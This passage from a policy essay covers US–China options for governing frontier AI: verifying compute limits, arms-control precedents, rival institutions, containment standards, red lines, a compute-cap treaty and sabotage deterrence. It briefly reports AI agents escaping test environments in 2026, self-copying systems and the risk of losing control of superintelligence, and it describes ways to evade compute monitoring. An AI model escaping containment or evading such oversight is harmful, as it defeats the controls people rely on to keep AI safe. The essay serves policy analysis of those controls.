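Recent experiments are encouraging but small. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) checked training with quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour and occasional replays. Their largest test was at the scale of 2 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), a team led from Peking University, consider it prohibitively expensive to prove an entire large run cryptographically. They instead prove how well a finished model performs on chosen text, without revealing the model. For the operations their system covers, this took 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion parameters. Such a proof might help enforce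 a limit on abilities, but it doesn't show how much compute was used in training.

### Devices on chips and network links

AI chips could provide evidence of what they run. Many already have features that let them run only approved software, or let two parties run an agreed program on their private data without showing it to each other. A chip with these features could sign a certificate recording which code and data it had used, and the developer would declare its runs and hand over the certificates. UK AISI has tried some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic.

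Security features built into chips are vulnerable because the country under inspection has the chips and can take them apart. These features have a poor record even against attackers with small budgets. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired afterwards, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues expect any new feature to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

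Separate devices avoid part of this problem because they can be simple, and both countries can design and examine them together. Some would record samples of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power. If a company declared a 60-day run but its chips drew full power for 90 days, inspectors could ask about the extra month. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes placing a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It does not address hidden chips.

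Harack and colleagues think countries might deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. A precise system might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, and the strongest version would need newly designed networking hardware. A cruder system with one sensor per rack would be quicker to install but would leave more room for cheating. At a site with a million chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 50,000 chips. That is more than enough for a 10²⁶ run in 90 days but far too few for a 10²⁷ run, so the cruder system would work only for the higher limit.

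### Whistleblowers and spies

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three use chips and sensors, and the other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The layers that depend on people need little new technology, and countries could use them first.

Whistleblowing can work only if employees can see what their company declared and meet inspectors in private. A large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini. But a violator could confine the work to a small, closely watched group, and that group can shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to American inspectors would also take a serious personal risk, even if Beijing had promised protection.

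Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, which makes it hard to convince anyone else that a violation occurred.

These methods also make technical cheating harder, because someone has to tamper with the chips or build the hidden site, and that person may talk. Baker and colleagues can't say how reliable the methods would be on their own.

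### What nuclear inspections achieved

Arms control shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible partly because negotiators had new ways to verify compliance. Under the later START treaties, Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random, in exchange for confidence that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

The IAEA's record is more mixed. Its inspectors have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine while many more use nuclear power. But in the late 1980s and early 1990s they concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. The agency then began to judge all the evidence about a country together. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could likewise miss secret ones.

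The closest parallel to a compute limit is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Like a compute limit, it allowed an activity up to a certain size, and the two sides argued over how accurately they could measure that size. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty came into force two years later. This suggests that governments may be more willing to accept a limit after their own experts have tried the measurements together.

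Inspectors who find an illegal missile can watch its owner destroy it, but an illegally trained model can be copied before anyone finds it. This makes a limit on AI harder to verify, because inspectors would have to catch a forbidden training run while it was still going on. Shavit suggests flagging runs that reach a fraction of the real limit and sampling chips throughout each run, which would require more inspections.

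### What inspections give away

Inspectors in a data centre would learn what hardware it uses and how its owner protects it. Training records are far more sensitive because they contain the company's data, methods and finished model. After the American accusations of industrial-scale copying, no American developer will want to show its training records to Chinese inspectors. Armed forces and intelligence agencies in both countries would be even more reluctant.

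Revealing the location of data centres might help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Nuclear inspectors work under constant escort. An AI developer that didn't want inspectors inside its data centres could remove the data storage from selected machines and send the machines to a neutral site for inspection.

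A more ambitious answer is a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. The developer would send its encrypted model and training records there, and the inspectors would send secret tests. The centre's computers would run the tests, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. Hashes would show that the developer had supplied the model it trained. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also describes verification as independently confirming how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly.

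Such a data centre would need chips that neither side had secretly altered. This would be difficult to confirm, because Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They also say that a realistic plan for the building still needs research.

### Which research the two countries could share

Joint safety research can also pass on capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four risks: the work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. The paper then compares four areas of research.

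Methods for testing dangerous abilities are among the harder things to share, because they can also be used to improve a model. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks. Sharing infrastructure is also risky, because a partner could use the computers for something dangerous or insert a backdoor.

Research on verification and common procedures looks safer. A method for measuring training compute doesn't make a model more capable. Joint research still carries some risk, since a partner could plant a flaw in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws. They also cite a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised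 nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

This ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the paper doesn't weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. Some of its authors, including one of the two lead authors, work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and has an interest in such cooperation. But the paper gives specific reasons for its ranking, which American and Chinese officials could apply to their own plans.

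In the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has proposed, officials could safely discuss when a company should test, who should approve a release and what counts as an incident. They should not share the hacking tasks used in the tests or the techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

The two countries could also start on the verification research that the Venice signatories called for in 2024. In one modest version of the Joint Verification Experiment, each side would train a small, unimportant model, hide a violation in some of the training runs, and let the other side's experts look for it. Neither country would have to reveal a frontier model or accept a limit first.

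## Proposals for a shared regime and the institutions that could host it

Joint experiments on verification would need an organiser, and a limit on AI development would need a permanent body to receive declarations, send inspectors and settle disputes. No institution does these things for AI today. Several existing bodies could expand to take on these tasks, but the United States and China rarely favour the same one.

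### The AI summits

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists the United States and China among them. The declaration says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and that countries should deal with the danger together, but it gave nobody the power to test or stop a model.

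| Summit | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

Of the two texts that both countries signed, only Bletchley's is mainly about frontier risk, and the Biden administration signed it for the United States. The Delhi Declaration is non-binding and mostly promotes wider use of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the Trump administration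 rejects binding rules. That may be right, but the signature is weak evidence because the declaration commits its signatories to so little.

The summits have no permanent staff, and each host largely sets the agenda. This helps explain why their focus shifted from catastrophic risk to economic development in little more than two years. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and could return the focus to catastrophic risk.

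### Safety institutes and the United Nations

The network of national AI safety institutes has the most relevant technical skill. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members compare test methods and sometimes test a model together. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined an open-weight model from Meta. The institutes have no power over developers beyond what their own governments give them.

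The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI but kept it in the network, as Brookings noted in March 2026. China is not a member, and admitting it would be hard in practice because it has no real equivalent of CAISI to send. The other members would also have to decide which hacking tests they were willing to discuss in front of a Chinese delegation.

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every UN member, first held in July 2026. Neither can produce binding law, and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI, according to the international law professor Magliveras (2026).

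China supports both the panel and the Dialogue. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members and lost by 117 votes to two. That same month Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, complained in Delhi that the Dialogue and similar forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

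The panel could still be useful to the two governments. American and Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept each other's estimate of the danger, but they might accept one from scientists whom neither government employs. The US vote against the panel makes that harder, because it makes the findings easy for the White House to dismiss.

### China's Action Plan and its new organisation

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump released his own AI Action Plan. Its 13 points cover safety but are mostly about development, including infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy use and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Xi promoted it at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public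 good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

Magliveras explains that the founding agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so the organisation couldn't host an agreement like the one Bessent described on military decisions. Its purposes include addressing AI risks collectively, but its listed functions are to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, build skills, encourage open-source development, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. They don't include inspecting data centres or testing models before release.

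A Council of all members makes the decisions, supported by a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide, and it tries to reach consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would be a quorum, and 18 votes could then carry a decision for the whole organisation. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves.

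On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and ten African countries, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, Xinhua reported.

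WAICO will exist once three countries have ratified the agreement. Russia's government accepted it in mid-November, according to the Russian state news service Vesti, so one more country may be enough. Magliveras thinks the low threshold is risky because two members would be a quorum in an organisation of three, and WAICO could become a bilateral arrangement that is global only in name.

Magliveras also thinks WAICO could issue binding principles that the UN would find hard to ignore. But China would be the only country they bind that develops frontier models on a large scale, and it could adopt the same rules at home without an international organisation. China's Foreign Ministry has said that WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. WAICO may do this well, but this work is different from containing the most dangerous models.

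### The American refusal and the risk of rival clubs

Before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. On 19 November, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to manage its bad elements carefully, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

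Kratsios had given the reasoning in February, arguing that each country should govern AI according to its own needs, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out poorer countries. He also warned that governments could use safety as an excuse for "tyrannical control". Instead of global rules, he offered other countries American chips and models, with loans to help pay for them.

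According to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the United States signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains on 15 November with nine partners in its own Pax Silica group: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer described WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to spread Chinese technology. She thought it might attract countries that couldn't afford the best American models and disliked following rules they hadn't written, but she wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed it was gaining ground.

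Rival groups could write incompatible rules for AI agents. China's internet regulator has published an initiative on governing agents worldwide, and Kratsios announced an American programme for agent standards. If the two sets of standards contain different rules for identifying agents or recording their actions, an investigator in one country may be unable to trace an agent from the other. The larger problem is that neither WAICO nor Pax Silica includes both countries, so neither could supervise a limit on both.

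China is contributing to the fragmentation it criticises. The chair's statement from WAIC in July expressed concern about fragmented governance but also welcomed WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai. However, Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, and countries that are in both could pass test methods or incident reports between them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk", so some American allies would also welcome a broader arrangement.

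### Altman's one-page deal

Altman proposed the least demanding agreement. He told Fortune in September 2026 that Trump and Xi could write a useful deal on a single page and would both deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Under the terms reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026), neither country would risk losing control of AI to beat the other. Both would set rules on development, testing and alignment that a company had to satisfy before going further. The two governments, or an international body, would check that nobody was breaking the rules or "running away" with too much power. Altman thought a ban on recursive self-improvement alone would probably not be enough.

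How much verification a shared regime needs depends on who does the checking. The two governments could start soon if each supervised its own companies and informed the other, but each would have to take the other's word. Overseeing each other's laboratories would require most of the inspections and devices that researchers are still developing.

A one-page deal would leave out the hard questions, such as which tests to use, what counts as a pass and who may enter a data centre. The Lowy Institute's *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net* argues that even a weak deal would set a new baseline for later treaties, according to a summary by the Belarusian news site Charter97. The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons gives this argument some support, since it is only one sentence long and both governments still stand by it.

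Altman's clause about power is harder to defend than the proposal's brevity. He wants to prevent one country from gaining a decisive lead, but the United States is ahead. If McGuire is right that no leading country has ever signed away its overall advantage in a critical technology, American negotiators would remove that clause first.

### Shared testing methods

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a new international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have endorsed the idea, according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

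Common test methods need little verification at first, because a developer can follow them on its own machines. But when the results matter, a company that wants a good score can test its model half-heartedly, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell. Outside testers would therefore eventually need access to the model.

Security officials could object that the testing methods might help a rival improve its models. To limit that risk, the two sides could keep the hardest tasks secret and practise on open-weight models. This would leave out the secret models that worry governments most, but it would show whether American and Chinese testers can get the same result from the same model, which any agreement based on test results requires.

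### A body for containment and incidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to deal with AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set containment standards, which are rules for keeping a model inside its test environment, and keep a registry of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The signatories wanted companies to adopt strict standards immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body, Reuters reported.

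Containment is easier to check than a limit on training. An inspector could examine which connections lead out of a test environment, who can open them and what the logs record, without seeing the model's parameters or training data. The inspector would still have to know about the test, so the scheme depends on companies declaring their tests.

LeCun did not sign. He argues that the recent escapes were mostly engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat to humanity. That is a good argument against some of the larger claims about AI but hardly one against this proposal, since other industries use engineering standards to deal with engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems, but European law can do little about a test in California or Beijing.

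The registry faces more resistance than the standards, because companies and governments would often rather keep an escape quiet. The scientists allowed for this by asking that the registry become public only eventually. In a September speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio had made a related request for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also asked governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. Insurers might do some of the regulators' work by charging more to cover laboratories with poor containment.

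The White House accord and China's draft export ban both cover this danger, but neither sets a binding domestic standard for containment. A country gives up very little by keeping its own models inside a test environment, and its rival gains no advantage from the delay. Of the proposals that would change what developers do, such a standard would probably require the smallest sacrifice.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

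More than 200 prominent people, including AI researchers and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on dangerous uses and behaviours that no country would allow. Examples include AI systems that develop chemical weapons or copy themselves without human involvement. These two examples resemble two of the IDAIS red lines from Beijing. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a possible path in which countries would draft the lines, scientists would publish standards for checking them, international forums would endorse the result, and governments would eventually negotiate a binding treaty.

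Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement. Xiaomeng Lu pointed out in the DigiChina forum that China has a commercial reason to show sympathy for the signatories, but Trump has rejected global rules of any kind.

Critics can also point out that a short list of forbidden behaviour is easy to endorse but hard to apply. When GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the British test network, nobody could say with authority whether it had crossed the line on cyberattacks. Supporters can reply that governments often agree on a principle first and define it later, and that scientists have little reason to write detailed standards until someone asks for them. But models are improving faster than treaty negotiators usually work, so if governments take two years to define a line they have agreed on, models may already have the ability it describes.

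### A treaty that caps training compute

MIRI has drafted a much stricter treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². It would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The limits would stay in place until developers could continue without risking a catastrophe.

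The cap is well below the compute companies already use to train models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used almost six times the cap to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used 66 times the cap for GPT-5. MIRI chose a low number because better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires, and it wanted a margin of safety.

A low cap is very hard to check from outside. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, too little power to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten think a careful count would still miss a million chips. That many could support about 3,000 such runs at once.

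MIRI proposes controlling the chips. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored site. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s together perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would need roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cheater who wanted to finish sooner would have to secretly connect many small clusters.

Support comes mainly from people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Some politicians agree with the goal. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

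Opponents can fairly say that the treaty would require governments to monitor a great many ordinary businesses and tell scientists what they may not study, because of a danger that experts dispute. MIRI accepts that the political will does not exist, but replies that the draft shows what would be technically sufficient, so governments would have a plan ready if an accident or a sudden advance changed their minds. That is a sensible reason to write such a treaty, but it doesn't make the low cap easier to enforce on a government that signed only because of public pressure after an accident.

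### Sabotage in place of agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one country came close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that damage a training run, and might end by bombing data centres. The three expect this threat to stop any country from trying, and call the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

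The race game described earlier shows how the threat of sabotage could deter racing. With no risk of catastrophe, a country gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and, when it does, leaves the lone racer with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 if *q* is above one third. Sabotage doesn't have to succeed every time to deter a country from racing, but that country has to believe its rival would carry out the threat.

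Deterrence doesn't require inspectors, but it does require good intelligence, because a country must find a rival's project before it can sabotage it, and must recognise when the project is becoming dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

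The worst risk is that sabotage starts a war, since an attack on a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. An attack could also come too early, because of a mistaken report, or too late, after someone had copied the model. Defenders of the idea answer that nuclear deterrence has also depended on uncertain threats, and that countries would begin with cyberattacks, which rarely lead to war. They add that governments should prepare for sabotage because rivals are likely to attempt it whether or not anyone recommends it.

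The preference for cyberattacks also undermines the incident channel. If both countries had a policy of sabotaging each other's training runs, neither would believe a message saying that an intrusion into its AI laboratory was an accident.

A treaty can also allow sabotage. MIRI's draft would let its members use cyber operations, and ultimately military force, against a country that was building superintelligence. Wang has since put more emphasis on control. According to VOA, he wrote in an essay on 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

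### Two countries first, or everyone from the start?

Washington and Beijing could build a regime by agreeing on a text and then inviting other countries to join. The Lowy Institute article argues that an effective global regime will require a deal between the two. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing followed this pattern. After years of failed negotiations, American, Soviet and British diplomats finished the text in less than two weeks, and more than 100 countries signed it within months. By contrast, a much larger group of countries spent over a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and even then separate agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union helped them finish.

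Two parties can also keep discussions of their models' capabilities secret more easily than a hundred could. Trump refuses to work through global institutions but has been willing to make arrangements with Xi.

Bengio made the opposite case to the Security Council, arguing that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said at WAICO's launch that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The victims of an escaped agent may be in neither country, as Australia found. Countries that had no part in writing the rules might see a bilateral deal as a way for two leaders to protect their position, and may feel free to ignore the rules or host companies that want to avoid them.

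Including every country slows negotiation and also changes its priorities. In a large body, the many countries without frontier laboratories will reasonably ask for access to AI before they ask for limits on it. The Delhi Declaration and WAICO's agreement both show this, with long passages on sharing benefits and little on dangerous models.

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents, in their original languages, to find common ground for a first bilateral text. It finds strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concerns about algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems, and support for involving many kinds of people in governance. Both sides were also interested in using AI to improve safety.

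Reliability looks like the most useful of these topics, because it leads to discussion of test methods and accidents. Transparency is riskier, since an American company may take it to mean explaining a decision to a customer, while a Chinese regulator may expect the company to file its algorithm with the state. The study measures what organisations wrote, which is easier to align than what they do. Its documents predate the agent escapes of 2026 and the Chinese draft that mentions them, so it probably understates how much the two governments now have in common on containment.

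The choice between the routes depends on what the agreement covers. Two governments can run an incident channel or compare tests by themselves, and others can copy the arrangement if it works. A cap on compute would also have to include the countries that host large data centres and those that make chips or chipmaking machines, because a developer in the US or China could otherwise move a forbidden run to a third country. Chinese companies already rent chips in Malaysia.

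One of those places is Taiwan, the home of TSMC, and Beijing would not accept Taiwan's signature on a treaty between states. The IAEA has already dealt with that problem. Taiwan is not a member, but the agency has inspected its nuclear sites for decades under agreements that involve the United States.
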